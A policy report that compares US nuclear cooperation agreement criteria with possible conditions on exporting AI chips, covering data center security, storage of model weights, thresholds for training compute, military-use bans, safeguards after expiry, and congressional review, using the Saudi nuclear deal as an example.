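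These terms are more specific than the conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets for selling H200s to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to describe the physical security at the receiving site, but lists no measures that the site must have. BIS has more experience of detailed vetting from a programme for overseas data centers, which it created in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). IFP recommends that programme as a model for large projects.

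Auditors can check much of this with ordinary methods. They can inspect doors and cameras, compare entry logs with staff lists and hire specialists to try to break into the network. An audit gives evidence only about the defences that the testers tried, and new vulnerabilities may appear after it ends. Incident reports help between visits if the operator detects intrusions and discloses them.

The clause is weakest when the intruder is the host government. Abu Dhabi would be responsible for protecting data centers that its own intelligence service might want to enter, and a company there would find it hard to refuse an official order. Nuclear physical security has a similar problem, but international inspectors can detect missing material. They could not detect copied data by checking that the hardware was still in place.

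Confidential computing offers some protection. The chip keeps a customer's data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, and sends the customer a signed report of the software it is running. The customer releases the decryption key only if the report is correct, so the building's operator should never be able to read the data. Nvidia's chips support a version of this, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

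IFP prefers American-run cloud services in countries that are not close allies because the operator can screen customers and withdraw access. An American operator still has to obey local law, so a clause on operators would work better if the host government also promised not to demand access to customers' systems.

### Approved storage of model weights

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium need fewer further steps to become a bomb than other nuclear material, so the United States must approve their storage in advance. The most comparable product of an AI data center is the weights of a powerful model. Someone who steals them gets the result of months of computing and can run the model on other chips. A storage clause might read:

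> The importing country shall ensure that anyone who keeps the weights of a covered model on covered chips or connected systems does so only at sites, and under security measures, that the United States has approved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has regulated model weights before, though never their storage in this form. Its earlier control, part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) (the Diffusion Rule), covered only the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS rescinded that control in November 2026.

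The conditions for H200 sales to China still include a narrower restriction. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user, or to anyone without BIS's authorisation. They must also prevent prohibited military users from remotely accessing any algorithm trained on the chips.

An inspector can weigh plutonium and notice a shortfall. Counting weights is of little use because a thief leaves the original behind. The operator has to stop copies from leaving, and the size of the file helps. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. The time needed to send it out depends on the connection:

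- at 10 gigabits per second, about 13 minutes;
- at 10 megabits per second, about 9 days.

The slower connection can still carry roughly 200,000 words of text per second, enough for a large chatbot service. An operator that capped outgoing traffic would have days instead of minutes to notice a theft. Scher and Thiergart recommend a broader approach that combines strong security to keep weights inside a data center with close monitoring of the site. A cap is less practical where customers generate video or move large datasets. It also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte.

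Developers who deliberately publish their weights pose a harder problem. An Emirati laboratory could train a powerful model on American chips, store it as agreed and then release it for anyone to download. Secure storage would serve no purpose if the clause allowed this. But if the clause restricted publication, the United States would be asking foreign laboratories to accept a limit that American developers do not face at home. The Diffusion Rule avoided the issue by excluding published models from its controls.

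A compromise would require consultation before publication only for models above a stated level of capability. Officials would then have to test the model or trust the developer's tests, which is very different from approving a storage building. The United States would also have only one chance to object, because nobody can recall weights after their release.

### Consent to very large training runs

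Training is a rough equivalent of enrichment and reprocessing, over which the United States keeps a veto, because it turns general-purpose computing power into a particular model that may have dangerous abilities. The comparison has an obvious weakness: few countries enrich uranium, whereas thousands of companies train AI models. A consent rule for training would have to ignore nearly all of them:

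> The importing country shall ensure that no one uses covered chips for a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without prior US consent.

The figure is only an example. The Bureau of Industry and Security used it in the Diffusion Rule to decide which unpublished models' weights to control. The number of operations in a run depends on four quantities:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

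If an H200 averages 40 percent of its peak of 990 trillion operations per second, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. Dividing that figure by the number of chips gives the length of the run in days.

| H200s | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 760 (BIS's remote-access limit) | 10.5 years |
| 7,600 | 13 months |
| 50,000 | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

BIS's remote-access limit is therefore much stricter than a consent rule at 10²⁶ operations would be. It is also easier to check, because officials can count chips, whereas to enforce a limit on operations they need to know how the chips have been used.

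#### Measuring use

Usage reporting would start with the records that cloud companies keep for billing, which show who used how many chips and for how long. An operator would send the totals to its government or to BIS. The figures can show that a customer had enough computing power for a large training run, but not whether it trained a model or answered millions of questions with an existing one.

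Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger method called compute accounting. The data center keeps a log of everything its chips do and proves that the log is accurate. If too little unexplained chip time remains for a prohibited run, inspectors can be confident that no such run took place.

The proof becomes harder as sites grow. A data center with 50,000 H200s has about 18.3 million chip-days in a year. The operator would have to account for 84 percent of that time to rule out a secret run that needs 2.9 million chip-days. With 500,000 chips, the share rises to more than 98 percent.

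Inspectors also need to detect false logs. They could rerun selected parts of the recorded work, which requires a data center that both sides trust with the customer's code and data. They could also infer the type of work from outside measurements such as electricity use, though Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a determined state.

They are more optimistic about restricting connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links and a very slow link to everything else. It could still answer questions in text, but could not efficiently exchange the constant updates that a large training run requires. This would need only small changes to existing technology, plus physical access to check that nobody had added a cable.

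A secure processor attached to each chip could also record or limit the chip's work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they cautioned that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on billing records and inspections.

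#### Runs that stay below the threshold

A developer could split a run among several data centers so that none reached 10²⁶ operations. Participants in Tang and Tran's working group noted that if a developer can split its work across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold may have to be ten times lower than the size of the runs officials want to control. The lower threshold would cover many more companies. Cloud providers might also have to compare payment details, login times and usage patterns across accounts, which would expose universities and ordinary businesses to surveillance. Other participants thought that a well-chosen threshold would still affect only very large clusters.

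Bilateral agreements make it easier to split a run between countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because neither government would see a violation. Only the United States would receive both countries' reports, so it would have to combine them and identify the common customer.

A fixed threshold also loses its meaning as training methods improve, since developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart add that governments may eventually need to consider work done after the main training run and the computing a model uses while it answers. A company could download a published model and improve it for far less than training one from scratch would cost. Officials could lower the threshold, but the number of requests would then grow.

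Foreign companies might object even to a threshold that worked perfectly. A laboratory requesting consent would have to tell the US government about its next model, perhaps months before release, while competing with American companies. Washington could limit the disclosure by approving categories of training in advance. The United States has done something similar in nuclear trade, giving Japan long-term consent to reprocess spent fuel at listed facilities. Advance consent for named laboratories would reduce paperwork and delay, but the rule would then depend more on who was training the model than on what the model could do.

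Nuclear customers' commitments also vary in how binding they are. The National Academies note that Taiwan, like the UAE, made a legally binding commitment not to enrich uranium, while Mexico and Vietnam made political commitments to buy their fuel on the international market. A country with no plans to train very large models could similarly promise to use foreign ones. It would give up little at first, but it might regret the promise if its own AI industry grew.

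### No military use

Section 123 prohibits using anything transferred for a nuclear explosive or "any other military purpose". A clause for chips could be equally short:

> The importing country shall ensure that no one uses covered chips, or models trained on them, for military or intelligence purposes.

BIS already imposes similar requirements on H200 sales to China. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence uses or users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It must also confirm that prohibited military users will not get remote access, and must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

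Officials can check names on a list more easily than they can check how chips are used. The same chip can help a hospital read scans or an air force choose targets, and in both cases it mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Location data, chip counts and electricity bills don't show what the chips are used for. Inspectors might find out by reading the customer's code, but few companies would allow that, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to find.

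In China even the list of users is unreliable. CNAS doubts that a company such as Alibaba would report its customers to Washington against the Communist Party's wishes, especially as Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. It also cites research on organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese armed forces. Nearly three quarters were civilian companies that reported no state ownership, so an exporter who looked only for military companies would miss most of these contractors.

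The distinction is hardly clearer in the United States, where the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $800 million in total with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A Gulf company could likewise train a general model for civilian customers and sell it to the defence ministry a year later. Under a strict reading of the clause, that sale would turn a lawful training run into a violation, even though nothing inside the data center would look different on the day of the sale.

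A complete ban on military use faces a more basic problem in the UAE, because BIS's July 2026 rule already lets the Emirati armed forces receive advanced chips without a licence. The nuclear wording would exclude those forces, so an AI chip agreement with the UAE would need a narrower clause. It could prohibit work on weapons of mass destruction and any use by the armed forces or intelligence services of a country of concern, while allowing Emirati forces to use the chips.

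Even the narrower clause would depend mainly on human sources. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to be effective, because an employee may know what a model is for even when no instrument can measure it. Tang and Tran ask whether the intelligence agencies are now best placed to make enforcement credible. But those agencies may be unwilling to reveal how they learned of a violation, which would make it hard for Washington to prove the violation to the other government.

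## Nuclear criteria with no workable counterpart for compute

The other four nuclear criteria depend on physical facts about nuclear material. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, each kilogram can be in only one place, and international inspectors already count it. Chips go out of date within years, anyone who holds a trained model can copy it, and no inspectorate covers either. Drafters could still adapt each criterion into a weaker rule. The draft clauses below, like the earlier ones, are original to this report.

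| Nuclear criterion | Why it works for nuclear material | Where the comparison breaks | Weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that last as long as the material | Plutonium barely decays during an agreement | Chips age quickly, but copies of model weights don't | Renewable terms; duties that run from each chip's delivery |
| Full-scope safeguards | A treaty and the IAEA already cover most customers | No treaty or inspectorate; Chinese chips | A declaration of all large data centers, or a ban on Chinese hardware |
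| Right to demand return | A country that gives up the material no longer has it | Copied weights stay behind | An end to supply and support; hosting by US operators |
| Control over what customers make with transferred technology | Plants and material are physical and hard to copy | Developers copy and alter models, and train new ones from them | Duties on the largest models trained on covered chips |

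### Safeguards that last as long as the material

Under section 123, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a customer must keep safeguards on American nuclear material and equipment, and on any plutonium it produces with them, for as long as they remain under its control. This duty continues even if the agreement expires or one government ends it.

A dispute with India shows why the wording on expiry matters. The United States had supplied two reactors at Tarapur under an agreement that ended in 1993. India claimed that it could then use the plutonium in the spent fuel for any purpose, including bombs. In *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, the Wisconsin Project, a Washington group that works against nuclear proliferation, called this an "implausible and stubborn reading" of the expiry clause. In *Tarapur*, it argued that making this claim already put India in breach.

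When the old terms expired, India offered to continue safeguards voluntarily. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/433* records two temporary extensions of those terms, first until the end of 1993 and then until 1 March 1994. Although the governments had known the expiry date for decades, the agency still had to extend the inspections a few months at a time.

The physics explains why Congress wanted permanent safeguards. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in plutonium weapons, has a half-life of about 24,100 years. After the 30 years that most agreements last, the fraction left is:

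0.5^(30 ÷ 24,100) ≈ 0.999

A country that had enough plutonium for a bomb on the day it signed would still have enough on the day the agreement ended.

#### How quickly chips lose ground

A chip does not decay like this, but its share of the world's computing power shrinks as other buyers install more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. This figure measures the capacity added each quarter, not the total in use. If the total grows at the same rate, a fixed block of chips keeps this fraction of its original share:

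fraction kept = 0.5^(months ÷ 9)

After 36 months, a site's share of the world's AI computing capacity would fall to 0.5⁴, or one sixteenth, of its original value, so a 1 percent share would become about 0.06 percent. Plutonium would take four half-lives, or about 96,400 years, to shrink by the same factor.

Epoch's estimates of total computing capacity suggest that one sixteenth is, if anything, too high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the total had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the block would have about one eighteenth of its original share after three years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate the share would fall to one twenty-seventh of its original size. Growth could also slow, and if the total doubled every 18 months instead of every nine, the block would keep a quarter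 of its original share.

Chips remain useful after their share has shrunk, though estimates of how long vary with the kind of work. Epoch AI measured how long developers kept using each chip design for "frontier" models, meaning the ten largest by training compute at the time of publication. For the five designs it studied from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median time from the chip's release to the last such model was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Because this period is counted from the chip's release, a data center that buys the chip two years later has less time to use it for frontier models.

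Owners can move older chips to less demanding work. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of their AI hardware over roughly five or six years, according to Fortune (2026), which also quotes an analyst who thinks the true economic life is much shorter. The National Law Review reports that the investor Michael Burry puts the economic life at two to three years, while Nvidia says its customers consistently use a figure of four to six years. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of useful life for some servers, while Meta lengthened its own.

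These are accounting estimates, and a chip that no longer earns back its purchase price can still run. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) said Google was still using seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity. A duty meant to cover a chip's whole working life would therefore need to last about eight years.

#### Weights that outlast the chips

Models trained on the chips create the opposite problem. Suppose an Emirati laboratory spends a month training a large model on 100,000 H200s. Eight years later, the operator has scrapped the chips and the agreement may have expired. But the model's weights are a computer file that can be copied without degrading, so the laboratory can still run the model on whatever hardware it then owns, including Chinese chips that no American rule covers.

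A clause that followed the nuclear wording would apply to the chips "so long as" they remained in the country, and would lapse when the last one was scrapped. If the clause also covered model weights, it would have no natural end, and nobody could check compliance. To confirm that a laboratory had deleted a model, an inspector would have to search every drive to which someone might have copied it.

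#### Whether short-lived chips make perpetual duties unnecessary

An obvious objection to permanent duties is that chips become obsolete, so a drafter should leave such duties out. If total computing capacity kept doubling every nine months for 30 years, it would double 40 times, and the original chips' share of it would fall to about a trillionth of what it was at first. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but the chips would be scrap well before then anyway.

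For the hardware, this is largely right if the danger is that a country will catch up with the United States, because then only that country's share matters. Its share matters much less if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen. An H200 that still works in 2033 will do as many operations per second as it does now, and 7,600 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 13 months. Better training methods would probably make the resulting model more capable than one trained on the same chips today.

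Old chips lag further behind new ones at running models than they do in raw speed. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But the analysts in Fortune noted that buyers can often make up for older chips by using more of them.

China's demand for chips gives old hardware a resale value. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. A Gulf operator that replaced its chips after four or five years could easily sell the old ones. If its duties under the agreement lasted only three years, they would end a year or two before it was ready to sell. The agreement could instead require the operator to destroy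 retired chips or obtain US consent to a sale.

The reply is stronger for weights than its supporters might expect, because models go out of date too. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Guarding a closed model's weights for decades achieves little if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. The gap may be wider in other fields, and it would grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing. Even so, a practical option would be for the duty to last until a model of similar capability was public. Officials would have to test models to decide when that had happened.

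Some duties on chips and weights therefore need to outlast the agreement, though none need to be permanent. A chip delivered in the last month of a five-year agreement will have nearly its whole working life left when the agreement ends.

#### Renewable terms and duties that survive expiry

Shorter terms would let the two governments update the rules. An agreement signed in 2027 with a 30-year term would still contain its original chip thresholds in 2057. With a five-year term, officials could revise the thresholds while most of the chips were still in use. Congress already requires data-sharing agreements under the CLOUD Act to be renewed every five years.

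Shorter terms would require more negotiation. With 20 partner countries, five-year terms would mean an average of four renewals a year, against fewer than one under 30-year terms. Automatic renewal would save work but would also leave outdated thresholds in place. Nuclear agreements include both models. Kerr and Nikitin list Australia's as renewing automatically for five years at a time after its first 30, while Argentina's expires in October 2027 unless both governments agree to extend it. The Argentine model suits chips better because both governments would have to decide whether to extend each agreement.

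A survival clause would cover chips that were still working when an agreement ended:

> The importing country's duties on security, retransfer and disposal shall continue for eight years after the delivery of each covered chip, whether or not this agreement remains in force.

Such a clause is harder to enforce than its nuclear equivalent. If a country has full-scope safeguards, the IAEA inspects under its own agreement with that country, so inspections continue when the American agreement lapses. American chip inspectors would have a right of access only under the American agreement, so the clause would have to preserve that right as well. A government that had ended the agreement in anger might ignore the clause.

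### Full-scope safeguards and the missing inspectorate

A country could use American fuel only in its power stations and still benefit militarily, because the imports would free its own uranium for bombs. Section 123 therefore makes continued supply to countries without nuclear weapons conditional on full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, not only those that use American exports.

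The safeguards requirement adds little to most customers' obligations because they have already accepted it under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty commits members other than the five recognised nuclear powers to give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. The standard safeguards agreement gives the agency a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all relevant material. American negotiators can therefore rely on a duty that the customer owes to an international body, whose inspectors do not work for the US government.

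Compute has no such treaty and no inspectorate. The agency in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement has been proposed but not created. The United States could send its own inspectors to check American chips, but full-scope inspections would also cover data centers that American companies had not equipped. The host government would have to open its whole computing industry to officials from a country whose companies compete with its own.

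#### Deciding which chips count

Drafters would also have to define "all" the chips in a country. Nuclear bombs require one of a few materials, which most countries have at only a few sites, but AI work can run on more ordinary equipment. A 2025 Fortune article describes a note from the investment research firm Yardeni Research on "distributed AI", which would use idle chips in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency-mining servers. Inspectors could not visit every part of such a network, though it can be slower than a cluster of AI chips.

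Scher and Thiergart would exclude ordinary chips and perhaps small sites from monitoring. But they warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could train a large model together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers. They also think searching a country for secret data centers would be difficult. They would rather track chips from the factory, because so few companies make them.

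#### Chinese chips

Tracking from the factory works best for chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of nearly all leading AI chips. Huawei's chips come through a separate supply chain, and Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

Suppose a country has 100,000 American chips and 20,000 from Huawei. American inspectors find all 100,000 in their racks, running hospital systems and translation services. The government has moved this civilian work off the Huawei chips, which now do the military work that the agreement forbids on American ones. This use of the American chips complies with the agreement, but American exports have made the military work possible, just as imported fuel can free a country's own uranium for weapons. Huawei would be unlikely to give Washington its serial numbers, so inspectors would have no independent list of Huawei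 chips to compare with what they found.

A partial substitute is a declaration that covers large sites regardless of the supplier:

> The importing country shall declare every data center above an agreed size, whoever made its chips, and shall admit US inspectors to check the declaration.

Electricity records would help with the check. Epoch uses a round figure of about 1,000 watts per chip, so 20,000 chips would need at least 20 megawatts before cooling. The grid company would know about a customer of that size. But its records would not identify the chips or show what they were used for, and a government could avoid attention by spreading the chips over many small sites.

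Some governments might accept a ban on Chinese AI hardware instead. Chavez includes one among his basic safeguards, and Humain has already promised not to buy from Huawei. If every large cluster in a country used American chips, safeguards on American exports would amount to full-scope safeguards. A ban is simpler than inspecting Chinese chips but is a much heavier burden on the country, which would depend on one foreign government for its computing power. The country would also have a strong reason to turn to Huawei as soon as a dispute with Washington began.

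The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) explains that Congress may approve a nuclear agreement with a country that refuses full-scope safeguards and then review one export licence about every 12 months. An AI chip agreement could likewise accept some unmonitored Chinese chips in return for a yearly check. India is a discouraging precedent, however, because the 2006 law that let the president exempt it from full-scope safeguards also let him exempt it from the licence reviews.

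### The right to demand return

If a customer country conducts a nuclear test or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied and any plutonium the country produced with it. Once the plutonium has left, the country can't make a bomb from it.

The right can be hard to use even for nuclear material. Under the agreement with India, the United States must first give notice that it is ending the agreement, stop cooperating and hold consultations. It must then invoke the right before the one-year notice period ends. The agreement does not mention nuclear tests, but it requires the two governments to consider whether a changed security environment, or similar actions by other countries, led to the crisis. India could therefore argue that a rival's test had justified its own.

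The agreement also gave India ways to prepare for a supply cutoff. The United States promised to support a strategic fuel reserve, and a spokesperson for India's ruling party said in 2008 that the reserve would keep the reactors running if other countries cut off supplies after a nuclear test. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the one-year period would give India time to find substitutes.

A return clause for chips would have another weakness, because nothing a chip importer does is as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, which seismographs around the world can detect. A government that had let chips go to China could dispute the serial numbers, blame a private company or say it was still investigating. Refusing to admit inspectors would be a clearer trigger, since both governments would know whether the inspectors had got in.

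#### Weights that stay behind

The larger problem is that the chips may already have been used to train a model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1 terabyte. Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, have 1.128 terabytes, enough for the weights and some working data.

Suppose a country trains this model on 100,000 H200s and then breaks the agreement. The United States demands the chips back, and the country returns all but eight. Those eight can still run the model, though only for a limited number of users at once. Even if the country returned every chip, it could run the model on Chinese chips or rent a server abroad. Recovering the chips would prevent the country from training its next model on them, but it would still have the first model.

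#### Cutting off supply, support and access

Ending new exports is the simplest substitute. Chip depreciation weakens the case for permanent duties but makes a cut-off more powerful. A country can run a reactor for decades and stockpile fuel for it, but it has to keep buying chips to maintain its share of world computing power. If world computing power grows at Epoch's rate, G42 would need the equivalent of 560,000 GB300s after three years to have the same share that 35,000 gave it at the start. A cut-off would therefore hurt within a year or two, provided that no other supplier could fill the gap.

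The United States could also require American companies to stop supplying software updates, repairs and spare parts. The chips would keep working at first. Over time, fewer would work as parts failed, new AI software might not support them, and operators would have to fix security flaws themselves. Ending support would do more to prevent future projects than to stop current ones, because a government that only wanted to run an existing model could avoid most of these problems by leaving its software unchanged.

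Hosting by US operators would work faster than having chips shipped back. If Microsoft or Amazon owned the chips and rented out their use, it could close a customer's account the same day. The operator could also keep the customer's model weights on its own systems and restrict downloads. But many customers would refuse to build a valuable model that they could not take elsewhere, and they would keep any weights they had already downloaded. The host government could also seize the building, in which case the American staff would have to lock the systems before they left.

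### Control over what customers make with American technology

The ninth criterion covers "sensitive nuclear technology", chiefly designs and know-how for enrichment and reprocessing. If a customer used American designs to build an enrichment plant, all the agreement's conditions would apply to the plant and its uranium, even if local companies had supplied every part. An enrichment plant is expensive, stays in one place and takes years to copy.

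The criterion also rarely applies in nuclear trade. The agreement with India, for example, allows transfers of sensitive technology only after an amendment, which the State Department has said it does not intend to negotiate. Customers buy chips, by contrast, to train and run models, so a rule on everything made with them would apply to nearly every customer from the first day.

#### BIS's attempt to control foreign-made weights

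BIS came closest to such a rule with the AI Diffusion Rule. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the rule extended US export law to certain model weights that developers abroad produced on advanced chips made with American technology. BIS adapted its existing rules on foreign factories, so the U.S. Department of Commerce's text refers to weights "produced by a complete plant" outside the United States.

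The comparison between a data center and a factory is reasonable for the first copy of a model but soon fails for models derived from it. Suppose a Saudi company trains a model on American GB300 chips. A Malaysian company obtains the weights and adapts them on Huawei chips, and a third company trains a smaller model on millions of the adapted model's answers. All three models depend partly on the American chips. If the rule covers only the first model, it misses the other two, but if it covers all three, it could eventually reach much of the world's software.

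If 30 percent of a reactor's fuel is American, nuclear accountants can treat 30 percent of the plutonium as subject to American conditions. No comparable formula exists for AI models. The Malaysian company might have used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the Saudi one, but that figure does not measure how much each contributed to the adapted model's ability.

#### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

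BIS took a different approach in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring licences to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel for BIS to treat a model as an item under export law, and to treat giving someone access to it as an export. The Harvard Law Review concluded that the letter targeted the models rather than particular outputs. BIS withdrew the controls less than three weeks later, after a review with the company, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

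The episode shows that Washington can restrict a model quickly if an American company controls access to it. A foreign laboratory with its own copy of the weights is much harder to restrict. BIS could threaten to cut off the laboratory's supply of chips, but it could not shut down the laboratory's servers. A promise from the laboratory's government would help more than another American rule, because that government could fine the laboratory or take it to court.

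#### A narrower rule

A workable promise would cover only the largest models and would not try to follow every descendant:

> The importing country shall ensure that no one transfers unpublished weights trained on covered chips using more than 10²⁶ operations to a company from a country of concern. This duty covers direct copies and versions that the original developer has adapted, and ends when a model of similar capability is publicly available.

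The agreement would need its own definition of weights, because it could not rely on the export classification in the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce. Like a storage clause, this one would leave a gap for developers who publish their weights. Inspectors could ask the developer for a list of authorised copies and examine its transfer logs, but they could not prove that no other copy existed. The clause would require the host government to investigate a leak and punish those responsible, but neither step would recover the weights.

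## What congressional review and published terms would achieve

American negotiators could let a foreign government sign a version of every clause proposed above that is too weak to matter. The nuclear model has two checks on the negotiators: Congress reviews the agreement before it takes effect, and the public can read it. Saudi Arabia is a good test of both checks because it signed a Section 123 agreement in July 2026 and is also buying American AI chips.

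### Blocking an agreement and approving one

"Congressional review" can mean that Congress may block an agreement by passing a resolution against it, or that the agreement cannot take effect without Congress's approval.

Nuclear law uses both powers. Congress may block an ordinary Section 123 agreement, but one that the president has exempted from any of the nine criteria takes effect only if Congress approves it. Because Congress has already enacted the minimum terms, the president needs further approval only to depart from them.

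The president's veto makes it hard for Congress to block an agreement through a joint resolution of disapproval. The president has already determined in writing that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to US security, and is unlikely to sign a resolution against it. Opponents therefore need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. If the agreement instead needs congressional approval, a majority in either chamber can stop it. The table is based on every member voting.

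| Procedure | Votes that would stop the agreement | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval, after a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | The agreement takes effect |
| Required approval | 51 senators or 218 representatives | The agreement does not take effect |

Congress used to have an easier method, the concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes effectively ended its use. Kerr and Nikitin point out that the Atomic Energy Act still provides for such a resolution when a president overrides the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but that passing one could invite a legal challenge.

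The act at least ensures that opponents can get a vote. Each chamber automatically receives a resolution when the 60-day review begins. If a committee has not reported it after 45 days, the full chamber considers it under expedited rules. The Senate's AI OVERWATCH bill would give committees 30 days' notice of certain chip licences, but no comparable way to get a vote.

Required approval also gives Congress something to bargain with. In the 2008 law that approved India's nuclear agreement, Congress permanently required presidents to keep its committees "fully and currently informed" of nuclear talks with any country. The drawback is delay, because Congress would have to approve several AI chip agreements a year if they had short terms, and members could hold one up over an unrelated quarrel with the country. A chip statute could avoid most of this delay by requiring approval only for agreements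 that depart from the statutory criteria, as section 123 does.

### The record on arms sales

Congress has more experience reviewing arms sales, which it can also block by joint resolution. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, but none has stopped a sale.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. But to save the rest of the package, he had already dropped the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. A count of blocked sales therefore understates what Congress has achieved.

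Congress has most of its influence before the formal notice. By custom, the State Department first shows a planned sale to the leaders of the House and Senate foreign affairs committees. Any of them can place an informal "hold" on the sale, and the department usually waits while it answers questions or adjusts the terms. Because the sale is still unannounced, officials can change it without embarrassing the buyer.

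But an administration can ignore a hold. In 2018 Senator Robert Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, held up sales of precision-guided munitions to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The following May the Trump administration declared an emergency, which let it skip the review period, and approved 22 sales. Congress passed three resolutions against them, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

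For chips, this record suggests that early consultation is more useful than a long formal review. A committee leader who sees a draft can ask for a stronger inspection clause before a foreign minister signs it. After that, the same request would mean reopening negotiations, and the administration will be defending the text. The duty to keep committees informed of nuclear talks turns part of this custom into law, but it does not let a member delay a signature.

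### The Saudi nuclear agreement in Congress

The US and Saudi energy ministers signed the nuclear agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, after more than a decade of intermittent talks. Earlier rounds had stalled over US demands that Saudi Arabia give up enrichment and reprocessing and accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. The Trump administration dropped both demands, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the deal. The president sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August.

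Democrats introduced resolutions of disapproval in both chambers. On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up the one sponsored by Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey. Three Republicans voted with every Democrat present (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, Reuters). One Democrat, Chris Murphy, was absent after a stroke. His vote would only have produced a tie, and a tied motion fails unless the vice president, a Republican, votes for it.

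Opponents needed far more than one or two extra votes to stop the agreement. The House would also have had to pass the resolution, and overriding a veto would have taken 67 senators if all of them voted, 18 more than supported the motion. In *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, Menton (2026) predicted in September that the agreement would probably enter into force because stopping it required a veto-proof majority. After the vote, the agreement was due to take effect on 14 December, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026).

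The timing of the submission also mattered, because a review still running when the congressional term ended on 3 January would have had to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress after winning the November midterms, as AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains. The review lasts 90 days of continuous session, but 14 December is 112 days after 24 August, so about three weeks of recess evidently did not count. That left the administration at most 20 days to spare before 3 January. In Responsible Statecraft's *Senate fails to block Trump’s Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), one arms control analyst complained that the agreement had reached Congress "very last minute right before a break for August recess".

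A Democratic Congress would still have faced a veto, but its committees could have questioned officials in public. The Atomic Energy Act requires the committees to hold hearings during the 60-day review. As of 30 November they had held none in public, according to an Arms Control Association brief published that day. A statutory duty evidently doesn't ensure hearings if the majority party doesn't want them.

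#### Whether Congress changed anything

The review did not change the text or attach conditions to exports. Congress's actions years earlier had more effect, and the size of that effect depended on how firmly Congress had acted.

The nine criteria had the most effect. The administration negotiated an agreement that it could present as meeting all of them, so it did not need approval from both chambers. The Additional Protocol is not one of the nine, so the administration only had to send Congress a report on leaving it out of the agreement, which it did in November 2025. The report did not change the outcome, but members learned of the concession eight months before the signing.

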